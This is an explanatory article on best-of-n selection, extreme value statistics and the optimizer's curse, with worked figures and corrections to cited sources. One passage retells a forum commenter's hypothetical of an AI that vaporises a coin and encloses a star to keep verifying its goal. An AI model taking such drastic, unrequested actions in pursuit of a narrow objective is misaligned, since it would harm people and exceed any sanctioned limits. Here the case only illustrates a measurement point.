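# Selecting the best of many: how strong optimisation produces extreme outcomes

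## What does it mean to optimise by taking the best of many?

Best-of-n selection means producing n candidates, scoring each one and keeping the highest scorer. An employer does this with job applications, a plant breeder with seedlings, and a programmer with a hundred answers from a language model to the same question. It is about the simplest form of optimisation, which is any search that steers towards results that would seldom occur by chance. Because it is so simple, we can calculate exactly how it changes the odds. Most of the tools come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

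The *base distribution* is how often each kind of candidate turns up before anyone chooses, and each candidate is a *draw* from it. The standard example is the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most draws fall near the mean and draws become rarer the farther they are from it. The thin far ends of the curve are its *tails*. Many real quantities look roughly normal because they are the sum of many small independent influences. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures the spread. About 68% of normal draws fall within one SD of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. On a test with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, a score of 160 is four SDs above the mean.

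The *score* is the number the chooser ranks by. The *true value* is what the chooser wants, and the *error* is the score minus the true value. For example, an employer who ranks applicants by an interview mark wants good work later. An applicant who interviews better than they work has a positive error.

### One draw against a million

In *Optimization Amplifies*, a post on the forum LessWrong about what kind of rigour AI safety research needs, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2018) gives a small example in which the chooser sees without error the number they care about. If a million independent draws are made from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, the chance that a randomly picked draw exceeds 4 is, by his figure, about 0.006%, while the chance that the greatest does is very close to 100%.

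The 0.006% is twice the correct figure because it includes draws more than four SDs below the mean as well as above it. The chance of a draw more than four SDs above the mean is about 0.0032%, or one in 31,600, which agrees with the 0.00003 that the statistician Rick Wicklin gives in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019).

If a single draw exceeds the threshold with probability p, then n independent draws all stay below it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the greatest of them exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability is 27% for 10,000 draws, the figure Wicklin also reaches, and 96% for 100,000. With a million draws, the chance that the greatest falls short of 4 is about 2 in 100 trillion, so Garrabrant's "very close to 100%" still holds after the correction. The error would have mattered at 10,000 draws, where a p of 0.006% would have given 45% instead of 27%.

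Loosely, the best of a million draws is a one-in-a-million draw. If each draw passes a threshold with probability p, at least one of n draws is likely to pass when n is near 1/p. In the mathematical blog post *The power of selection*, tsvibt calculates that with n = 1/p draws, the chance that none passes is (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e as n grows, so at least one passes with a probability of about 63%.

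The formula works for any base distribution, not just the bell curve, as long as p is calculated from that distribution. Whether the draws are independent matters more. A thousand near-copies of one candidate are worth little more than a single draw, and an employer whose hundred applicants all took the same course and learned the same answers has fewer than a hundred chances at something unusual.

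### Drawing many without choosing

A pool of a million draws from a standard normal distribution contains about 32 that exceed 4, and the pool's average stays within a few thousandths of 0. A draw picked at random from the pool has a 1 in 31,600 chance of exceeding 4, the same as if it were the only draw. Drawing more candidates puts more extreme ones in the pool but doesn't change the odds that a random pick is extreme.

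Ranking changes which member of the pool becomes the outcome, but it works only as well as the score does. If we rank the million by a number unrelated to their size, such as order of arrival, the winner is again a blind pick. So the gain needs both a large pool and a score that tracks the quantity in question.

This is also why ordinary draws are a poor guide to selected ones. In 97 cases out of 100, someone who inspected a thousand random draws would see nothing above 4, and might reasonably conclude that such values hardly ever occur. But the best of a million draws is almost always above 4. Garrabrant argues that any optimisation at all, even without an adversary, upsets small probabilities.

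### Two targets that differ by 0.002

Garrabrant's other example concerns a change in what the chooser is looking for. The draws are now spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the chooser keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is usually close to 0 or 1, with about equal probability, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million draws, the same change almost certainly moves the winner from next to 1 to next to 0.

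The reason is a narrow strip at the right-hand end. The point 1 is 0.501 away from the target of 0.499, while the point 0 is only 0.499 away, so any draw above 0.998 is farther from the target than any point on the left. A single draw lands in that strip with probability 0.002. If none of the n draws does, they all lie between 0 and 0.998, a range centred on the target, so the winner is equally likely to come from either side. Across both cases, the winner lies on the right with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.998^n, which is very nearly 1 − 0.5·exp(−0.002n).

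This gives a winner on the right with probability 51% for ten draws, 93% for a thousand, and within about one in a billion of 100% for ten thousand. With 0.501 as the target, the strip is at the left-hand end, and the probabilities of a winner on the right are 49%, 7% and about one in a billion. A chooser who applied both targets to the same n draws would get two different winners with probability 1 − 0.998^n. This is the formula from the normal example, with the strip in place of the tail.

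The result flips in this example because two candidates have nearly tied top scores but differ greatly in every other respect. If the target moves from 0.3 to 0.302 instead, strong selection picks a draw near 1 both times, because no draw on the left scores nearly as high. In general, a small change of target overturns the result of a hard search only when the top candidates are nearly tied.

A small scoring error can also move the outcome to the opposite end of the range. Suppose the true value is the distance from 0.501, but the chooser mistakenly scores by the distance from 0.499. The error is never larger than 0.002, yet strong selection leads the chooser to 1, where the true value is 0.499, instead of 0, where it is 0.501. The loss is 0.4% of the best available true value. The switch does real harm only if 0 and 1 differ in some way that the chooser cares about and that distance leaves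 out.

### Optimisation pressure in bits

Choosing the best of a million draws is stronger selection than choosing the best of ten. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI and reasoning, proposed measuring this strength in bits in the LessWrong post *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a way to measure how much of the whole space of outcomes a given set takes up, which can be simple counting if the space is finite. In that case, the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, divided by the total, is the probability of doing at least as well by chance. The amount of optimisation in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that probability, so each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization* (2026), which Yudkowsky last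 edited, counts a one-in-a-million solution as 19.9 bits.

In best-of-n selection, the winner is about a one-in-n draw, so the *optimisation pressure* is log2 n bits, and each doubling of the pool adds one bit.

| Draws (n) | Bits (log2 n) | Chance that the best normal draw exceeds 4 | Chance that moving the target from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.03% | 2% |
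| 100 | 6.6 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 27% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A normal draw above 4 has a rarity of about 15 bits, and a uniform draw in the strip of width 0.002 has a rarity of about 9. The chance of getting at least one such draw is 12% when the bits of selection are three short of the event's rarity, 63% when they equal it, and 98% when they exceed it by two. So five more bits, or 32 times as many draws, make an unlikely event nearly certain.

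The count log2 n describes the selection procedure, whereas Yudkowsky's recipe measures a particular result, so they differ slightly. By his recipe, the winner of a large pool averages about 0.8 bits more than log2 n. Even a single draw, with no selection, averages 1.4 bits, because the recipe counts luck as well as selection. For best-of-n selection, log2 n is the cleaner figure because it is zero for a single draw.

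Outside this simple case the unit is harder to use. Any 30 coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and anyone who decides afterwards that this was the desired string can claim 30 bits of optimisation for it. Yudkowsky raises this problem and answers that a supposed preference should count only if it makes later events easier to predict. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to compare against.

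Other objections came up in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, including that the measure ignores the number of trials and how much effort the search takes. Toby, a commenter, compared two tasks that each require outputting ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, and in the second, the bits must play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, all ones and all zeros, so that task scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code will do it. Vastly more strings would play as a pleasant song, so the second task scores fewer bits, but it is much harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to a mind that already sees the short program. It would be the harder of the two for a searcher who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal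 is that a certain coin should not land heads. Even if the AI vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone, it can score no more than about one bit.

Both cases show that bits measure how rare the result is under the base distribution, not how much effort it took or what side effects it had. A later commenter on the post suggests using "power" for the rarity of the result and "pressure" for the effort. The distinction matters little in best-of-n selection, because each trial is one random draw and the number of trials determines the number of bits. A search that learns from its earlier attempts can gain many more bits per trial.

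How far a given number of bits moves the outcome above the mean depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. A one-in-a-million draw, which corresponds to 19.9 bits, lies about 4.7 SDs above the mean of a normal distribution, by tsvibt's figures. A one-in-a-million draw from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 lies at 0.999999, which is only 1.7 SDs above its mean, and further selection can't take it past 1.

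## How far from the average does the best of n draws fall?

A one-in-a-million draw from a normal distribution lies about 4.75 SDs above the mean, and the best of a million draws usually lands near there. How much it varies around that point depends on the distribution of the maximum, which has a simple exact form when the draws are independent.

### The distribution of the maximum

Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1 falls below x. The greatest of n independent draws falls below x with probability Φ(x)^n, which is the earlier (1 − p)^n with p = 1 − Φ(x). tsvibt differentiates this to get the density of the maximum, nΦ(x)^(n−1)φ(x), where φ is the bell curve. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can be the greatest, φ(x) is the density of that draw at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 draws fall below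 it.

Similar reasoning makes the "one in n" rule precise. Define a draw's rarity as the chance that a fresh draw would beat it. A random draw's rarity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the winner's rarity is the smallest of n such numbers. Its average is exactly 1/(n + 1), whatever the base distribution, as long as ties don't occur. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives the matching rule for thresholds: if on average τ of the n draws pass a threshold, the chance that none passes approaches e^(−τ) as n grows. It follows that in 95 cases out of 100, the best of a million draws is between a one-in-270,000 draw and a one-in-40-million draw. That range of rarities is wide, but on the normal curve its ends are less than one SD apart, at 4.48 and 5.45 SDs above the average.

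The expected maximum, M_n, is the average of x weighted by the density above. It has no general closed formula. The web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing it and recommends numerical integration, with the results stored in a table.

| Draws (n) | M_n | SD of the maximum | Range that holds the maximum in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 to 2.80 |
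| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 1.80 to 3.48 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 | 2.68 to 4.05 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 3.38 to 4.56 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.27 | 3.96 to 5.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.25 | 4.48 to 5.45 |

The values of M_n for 10,000 and a million draws agree with those that DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) obtained by numerical integration in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*. Grossmann calculated the same range for a thousand draws and then checked it by simulation. For a quick estimate of M_n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, where ln is the natural logarithm. It comes within 0.01 of every M_n in the table. The third column comes from the same paper's formula for the SD of the maximum.

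For any normal distribution, the expected best of n draws is the mean plus M_n times the SD. On a test with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, the expected best score is 123 among ten people, 149 among a thousand and 173 among a million, provided scores that high still follow the normal distribution.

### An upper bound that needs no independence

M_n is at most √(2 ln n). To prove this, let X₁, …, Xₙ be n draws, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1, and let s be any positive number.

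1. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Hence exp(s·M_n) is at most the average of exp(s·max).
2. The quantity exp(s·max) is one of the n positive numbers exp(sX₁), …, exp(sXₙ), so it can't exceed their sum.
3. The average of exp(sX) for a single normal draw is exp(s²/2), so the average of the sum is n·exp(s²/2).
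4. Putting these together, exp(s·M_n) ≤ n·exp(s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives M_n ≤ (ln n)/s + s/2.
5. This holds for every positive s, so we may choose the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is s = √(2 ln n), and the bound becomes M_n ≤ √(2 ln n).

The proof does not require the draws to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the terms are related. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) makes this point and also gives a version for choosing the draw farthest from the mean in either direction. This is equivalent to picking the greatest of 2n numbers, each draw and its negative, so the ceiling becomes √(2 ln 2n). For a million draws, the ceiling rises only from 5.26 to 5.39.

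Only step 3 uses the normal distribution, and an inequality would be enough there. Another textbook, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), therefore proves the bound for all "sub-Gaussian" variables, roughly those whose tails are no heavier than a normal curve's. But the method gives no bound for a power law, because the average of exp(sX) is then infinite for every positive s.

### Better estimates than the bound

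For independent normal draws, the ratio of M_n to √(2 ln n) approaches 1 as n grows. The bound is a poor estimate of M_n, though people often use it as one. For a million draws it gives 5.26 instead of 4.86, and it would take nearly eight million draws for the best to average 5.26. DasGupta and colleagues recommend dropping the approximation unless n is "fantastically large".

They also show that using √(2 ln n) as a cutoff can miss real signals. Statisticians who look for a few real signals among many noisy measurements sometimes ignore everything below this value, reasoning that pure noise would seldom exceed the average value of its maximum. In a thousand simulations, each with 10,000 measurements and 60 real signals about 3 SDs in size, this cutoff found an average of 6.2 of the 60 signals. A cutoff near the true median of the noise's maximum found 13.6, but produced somewhat more false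 discoveries.

We can get a better estimate by looking for the height u that one draw in n exceeds. Far out, the chance that a normal draw exceeds u is close to φ(u)/u. At u = 4, for example, this is about 6% too high. Setting n·φ(u)/u equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

u² = 2 ln n − 2 ln u − ln 2π.

The unknown u appears on both sides, but on the right it sits inside a logarithm, so a rough value will do. Putting √(2 ln n) there gives u² ≈ 2 ln n − ln ln n − ln 4π, and taking the square root gives approximately

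u ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)).

This value, the refined centre, is still slightly below M_n, because it marks the point a single draw has a one-in-n chance of exceeding, and the best of n draws is on average somewhat beyond that. The expansion by DasGupta and colleagues corrects for this by adding γ/√(2 ln n), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

| Draws (n) | M_n | √(2 ln n) | Refined centre | Refined centre plus γ/√(2 ln n) |
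|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.37 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 4.80 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.77 | 4.88 |

Their best approximation is simpler still. They prove that for large n, the chance that a single draw exceeds M_n is close to e^(−γ)/n, or one in 1.78n. You can therefore look up M_n in a table of the normal distribution, which gives 4.87 for a million draws. The factor of 1.78 also explains the extra 0.8 bits in Yudkowsky's measure, since log2 1.78 is about 0.83.

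### Farther out, and more predictable

The average maximum of n normal draws grows without limit as n increases, but each further SD takes many more draws than the last. It takes four draws to reach an average of 1 SD above the mean, 27 to reach 2 SDs, about 440 for 3, 18,500 for 4, two million for 5 and 580 million for 6. Even ten billion draws, more than the number of people alive, reach an average of only about 6.45 SDs, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

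The expected maximum grows slowly because the normal tail gets steeper farther from the mean. The bell curve is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so near a distant point z, a further step of size d multiplies its height by about exp(−zd). Doubling the number of draws brings values half as common within reach, and these lie roughly (ln 2)/z farther out. Going from 10 draws to 20 adds 0.33 SD to the expected maximum, while going from one million to two million adds about 0.14 SD.

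The steepness of the tail also explains why the spread of the maximum shrinks as n grows. By chance, the winner's rarity varies by about the same factor in large and small pools. But the winner of a larger pool falls on a steeper part of the tail, where the same factor corresponds to a smaller difference in value. For large n, the SD of the maximum is close to 1.28/√(2 ln n). For a million draws, this formula gives 0.24, and the true value is 0.25.

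The best of ten draws may be barely above average or nearly 3 SDs above it, depending largely on luck. With a million draws, knowing n alone is usually enough to predict the winning value to within about half an SD. We can then learn more about that value from the size of the pool than from any single candidate, though we can't learn what else the winner is like.

### The Gumbel limit

As n grows, the distribution of the maximum also approaches a fixed shape, once we correct for its drift and shrinking spread. If we subtract the refined centre from the maximum and multiply the result by √(2 ln n), the probability that this rescaled maximum falls below x approaches exp(−e^(−x)).

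The formula follows from the rule about thresholds. The expected number of draws more than x/√(2 ln n) above the refined centre is close to e^(−x), so the chance that there are none is close to exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which peaks at 0, has a mean of γ and an SD of π/√6 (about 1.28), and is skewed to the right. The maximum is therefore more likely to fall far above its mean than equally far below it. In the table of exact values, the best of a million has a mean of 4.86, and its 95% range runs from 0.38 below that to 0.59 above.

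For normal draws, the distribution of the maximum approaches the Gumbel limit very slowly. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) quotes Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who studied the problem in 1928, on its "extreme slowness". In 1979 Peter Hall showed that, with the best choice of centre and scale, the largest gap between the true probability and the Gumbel one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n. With the standard constants used here, the gap shrinks slightly more slowly, and Ma and Tian (2025) show in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes* that it eventually behaves like (ln ln n)²/(16e·ln n).

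That leading term underestimates the error at ordinary sample sizes. For a million draws it gives 1.1 percentage points, while a direct calculation gives about 3. Even with 10^100 draws, Ma and Tian's fuller expansion still leaves a gap of nearly half a percentage point. None of this matters much if the draws are known to be normal, because Φ(x)^n is exact and easy to compute. The limit is more useful for understanding other base distributions.

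### If the base distribution isn't normal

Applying an order-preserving function to a quantity doesn't change which draw is best, but it can change how far the best draw is from a typical one. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity is normal with mean 0 and SD 1. The best of a million draws is typically about 4.83 SDs above the mean on the log scale. The quantity itself is then e^4.83, or about 125, while its median is 1. The distance therefore depends on the tail of whichever quantity the chooser cares about.

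Extra draws give the smallest gains when the distribution is bounded. For draws spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is n/(n + 1), which is about 0.999 for a thousand draws. Another 999,000 draws raise this by less than 0.001.

In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), which gives it a longer tail than the normal. The largest of n draws is like the time until the last of n light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes are independent and exponential with a mean of one year. The first failure comes after 1/n years on average. Because the lifetimes are exponential, the bulbs still working are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1) years on average. This continues until only one bulb is left, which lasts one more year on average. The expected maximum is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + γ, where γ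 ≈ 0.577. For a million draws, that is 14.4.

For an exponential distribution, each doubling of the pool adds the same amount to the expected maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, however large the pool already is. The SD of the maximum rises from 1 for a single draw to about 1.28. So as the pool grows, the maximum moves steadily outwards and its absolute position becomes no more predictable, although its spread does become small compared with its distance from the average.

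With a power law, the best draw falls much farther from the average. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for every x above 1, a power law with exponent 2. The one-in-n point is √n, and the expected maximum is close to √(πn). For a million draws, the expected maximum is about 1,800, while the average draw is 2. We can't state the distance in SDs because the variance is infinite.

| Base distribution | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 1,000,000 | Effect of doubling a large pool |
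|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | halves the distance to the edge |
| Normal, mean 0 and SD 1 | 3.24 | 4.86 | adds a shrinking amount (0.14 at a million) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | adds 0.69 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 56 | about 1,800 | multiplies by 1.41 |

With the power law, the outcome is extreme but unpredictable. The best of a million draws falls between about 520 and 6,300 in 95% of cases, and the ratio of the upper end to the lower stays at about 12 however many draws one takes. The expected value of about 1,800 is misleading because a few enormous winners pull it up. Half of all pools produce a winner below about 1,200.

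The Cauchy distribution is an even more extreme example. It looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. DasGupta and colleagues find that the median of the maximum grows in proportion to n. For a million standard Cauchy draws, that median is about 459,000.

If a distribution has a finite mean, its expected maximum must grow more slowly than n, though it can come as close to that rate as one likes. Correa, Mallmann-Trenn and Romero (2025) recall this result in *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics* and prove that the expected second-best draw can't grow as fast as the expected best. In their simulations, the gap between the two expected values widens quickly with n, yet in 99% of trials the ratio of the best draw to the second best stays roughly constant. The widening depends heavily on rare events, so the average outcome in a heavy-tailed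 pool can be a poor description of what usually happens.

These differences appear even at ordinary levels of selection. Someone who assumes a normal tail when the true one is exponential will underestimate how far the best of a thousand draws falls above the mean by a factor of about two. Data from the middle of the distribution may not reveal the mistake, because a curve can match the normal closely within 2 SDs of the mean and be quite different at 5. The mistake matters even more if the heavy tail is in the score's error.

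### Three limiting shapes

Suppose we can choose a centre and a scale for each n so that the rescaled maximum approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, and that this distribution isn't a single point. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the limit must belong to one of three families, up to a shift and a change of scale.

- **Gumbel**, with probability exp(−e^(−x)) of falling below x. The normal and the exponential distributions both lead here.
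- **Fréchet**, with probability exp(−x^(−α)) for positive x. This is the limit for power-law tails, and α is the exponent of the power law.
- **Weibull** (in its reversed form), with probability exp(−(−x)^α) for negative x and 1 above that. It arises only for distributions with an upper edge, such as the uniform, for which α is 1.

Maurice Fréchet identified one of the families in 1927. Fisher and Tippett showed the following year that there are only three, and in 1943 Boris Gnedenko proved which base distributions lead to each. The theorem does roughly for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages, except that it doesn't guarantee a limit. For example, there is no limit when each draw is the number of coin flips before the first tail. These counts are whole numbers, so the greatest of n moves in whole steps, and no rescaling can smooth them out.

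Some heavy-tailed distributions belong to the Gumbel family rather than the Fréchet family. A quantity whose logarithm is normal has a heavy tail by the usual definition, because the tail falls off more slowly than any exponential, but its maximum still approaches the Gumbel shape. The maximum of a bounded distribution does too if the distribution thins out fast enough near its upper edge. So a Gumbel limit gives the maximum's shape after rescaling, but not how far out the maximum lies or whether its spread shrinks.

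### When the draws are correlated

Every result so far except the upper bound assumes independent draws. Candidates often have something in common, which usually makes the gain from picking the best one much smaller.

The simplest case is a pool in which every pair of draws has the same correlation ρ. We can write each draw as the sum of two independent parts, one shared by the whole pool with variance ρ and one individual with variance 1 − ρ. Choosing among the draws can improve only the individual part. tsvibt analyses selection on one component of a sum, and the same arithmetic gives an expected maximum of √(1 − ρ)·M_n here.

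If the draws have a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million averages 3.44 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.86, about the same as the best of 2,000 independent draws. With a correlation of 0.9, it averages 1.54, the same as the best of ten independent draws. Correlation also makes the best draw harder to predict, because selecting among the draws does not reduce the variation in the part they all share. At a correlation of 0.5, the best draw has a standard deviation of 0.73, three times what it would be for independent draws.

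A plant breeder who raises a million seedlings from one randomly chosen pair of parents is roughly in this position. For a trait that depends on the added effects of many genes, the variance among siblings is about half the variance in the population, according to tsvibt's corrected figure. The breeder can make up for an unlucky choice of parents by trying other pairs, but not by raising more seedlings from the same pair.

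Correlation matters much less when it is only local. In a long series of daily temperatures, neighbouring days resemble each other, but days a year apart are almost unrelated once we have allowed for the season. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) calls draws weakly correlated if the resemblance dies out over a finite distance. We can cut the series into blocks much longer than that distance and keep the maximum of each. These block maxima are nearly independent, so the distribution of the overall maximum approaches one of the same three shapes. If the resemblance effectively disappears after 100 steps, a million draws are equivalent to at least roughly 10,000 independent ones. For normal draws, the expected maximum would then lie between about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, the value for 10,000 independent draws, and about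 4.86, the value for a million.

Much less theory exists for draws that are strongly correlated across the whole pool. Majumdar and colleagues report that there are very few exact results, and work through cases where some progress is possible, including Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) and the eigenvalues of random matrices. The three limiting shapes need not apply in such cases.

Dependence between draws can also raise the expected maximum, though only slightly. With a million standard normal draws, the expected maximum is the highest possible when exactly one draw always lands in the top millionth of the curve. It then equals the average value within that top millionth, about 4.95, which is 0.09 SD higher than for independent draws. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published this result in 1976, and DasGupta and colleagues use it to bound the independent case. By contrast, a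 million exact copies of one draw have an expected maximum of 0.

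## How much of the winning score is real?

The expected maximum M_n measures how far selection raises the score we rank by. If the scores contain errors, selection favours candidates with lucky errors as well as those with high true values, so the winning score is part true value and part error. When both parts are normally distributed, we can calculate the proportions exactly.

### True value plus normal error

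Suppose each candidate's true value is a normal draw with mean 0 and SD σ, and its score is the true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and SD σₑ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has variance σ² + σₑ². Let ρ now be the correlation between score and true value, rather than between two draws. Then ρ = σ/√(σ² + σₑ²), so ρ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the true value.

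1. Write each candidate's true value as ρ² times its score, plus a remainder. The remainder has zero correlation with the score, and for quantities that are jointly normal this makes the two independent.
2. Ranking by score therefore can't favour candidates with a high remainder. The winner's remainder averages 0, like everyone else's, and its expected true value is ρ² times its expected score.
3. The score has an SD of σ/ρ, so the expected winning score is (σ/ρ)·M_n.
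4. Multiplying this by ρ² gives an expected true value of ρσM_n.

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a thousand candidates, the score has an SD of 2 and the error an SD of 1.73. The winning score averages about 6.5, but the winner's true value averages only about 1.6. Without error in the score, the winner's true value would average about 3.2.

| Draws (n) | Expected winning score | Winner's expected true value | Expected error in the winning score | Best true value in the pool, on average |
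|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

In every row, a quarter of the winning score is real, because ρ² = 0.25. Selection still helps, since the winner's true value rises with n, but the error rises three times as fast. The top scorer among a thousand candidates has, on average, about the same true value as the best of 12. Making the score more accurate usually helps more than adding candidates. With a thousand candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the winner's true value as much as enlarging the pool to about 12,000.

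The winner's true value is also much less predictable than its score. The part of the true value that the score doesn't predict has an SD of σ√(1 − ρ²), or 0.87 here, and no amount of selection reduces it. With a thousand candidates, the winner's true value falls between about −0.1 and 3.4 in 95% of cases, and in about 3% of cases the winner is worse than an average candidate.

### The optimizer's curse

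The winning score is too high on average, whatever the distribution of the true values. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, where analysts estimate each option's value and recommend the option with the highest estimate. They assumed that each estimate is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero. The chosen option's estimate is still too high on average, so someone who always follows the recommendation should expect to be disappointed.

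In a simple case, three options all have a true value of exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with an SD of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 (M_3), all of it error. With n options the average is M_n, which rises with n. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty options from a textbook on artificial intelligence.

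The general proof takes two inequalities. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option m.

- The estimate for k is at least as high as the estimate for m, because otherwise the chooser would have picked m.
- The true value of k is at most the true value of m, because m is the best.

So the estimate for k minus its true value is at least as large as the estimate for m minus its true value. The second difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the first difference averages exactly zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the best option.

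The curse weakens when the options' true values differ a lot, because errors then seldom change which option wins. Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with an error SD of 1. At Δ = 1 the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At Δ = 3 the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at Δ = 1 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”*. The old figures still circulate, for example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), which reproduces a page of the original paper.

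Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler mention a company that compares several ways of developing one oil field, all of which depend on the same estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good and the ranking hardly changes. In their small example, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the two errors are always the same, the average overestimate is zero. The company may still be badly wrong about the oil, but the result is as likely to be better than expected as worse.

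Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently found the same bias in a 2007 paper on decision trees. Their trees contain many separate choices between two options, and the analyst estimates the average value of the whole tree. Each choice adds a small upward bias. Suppose a tree has 100 equally likely branches, each with two options of true value zero and an error SD of 1. The estimated value of the better-looking option in each branch averages 0.56, and so does the estimate for the whole tree. Averaging over 100 branches reduces the SD of the tree's estimate to about 0.08, so it looks precise, but it is still 0.56 too high on average.

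As Gelman points out, this doesn't make the decisions bad. Choosing the option with the highest estimate is still the best policy if the estimates are equally reliable and there is no other information. The mistake is to expect that option to achieve its estimated value. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. If several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

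### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true value before the estimate is known. With normal priors and errors, the result is a weighted average:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1/(1 + (σₑ/σ)²).

The weight α equals ρ². In the example with ρ = 0.5 and a prior mean of 0, a winning score of 6.5 gives a revised estimate of 1.6, which is the winner's expected true value.

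The correction takes the same percentage off the winning score however many candidates there are. The error in that score grows with n, but so does the score itself, so the same percentage removes more. More generally, the revised estimate is the average true value of all the cases that would have produced the same data. The choice depends only on those data, so learning that an option won adds no further information about it. If the prior is right, the winner's true value will equal its revised estimate on average.

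If all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, the correction doesn't change their order. Otherwise it can change which option wins. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programmes. The true number of lives saved per million dollars had a mean of 0 and an SD of 100, and the errors had an SD of 50. In the median run, the top programme's estimate was about 50 lives too high. Here α is 0.8, so the correction reduces an estimate of 250 lives to 200. After this correction, overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

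Then titotal made half the programmes speculative by giving their estimates an error SD of 200, with the same distribution of true effects. A speculative programme had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. By the formula ρσM_n, the best-looking of 15 well-studied programmes saves about 155 lives on average, and the best-looking of 15 speculative ones about 78. Picking from the well-studied group alone therefore beat picking the highest estimate overall. The correction multiplies well-studied estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. An evaluator using it chose a well-studied programme 90% of the time, picked the better of the two groups' leading candidates 75% of the time, and saved more lives on average than with any of the simpler rules.

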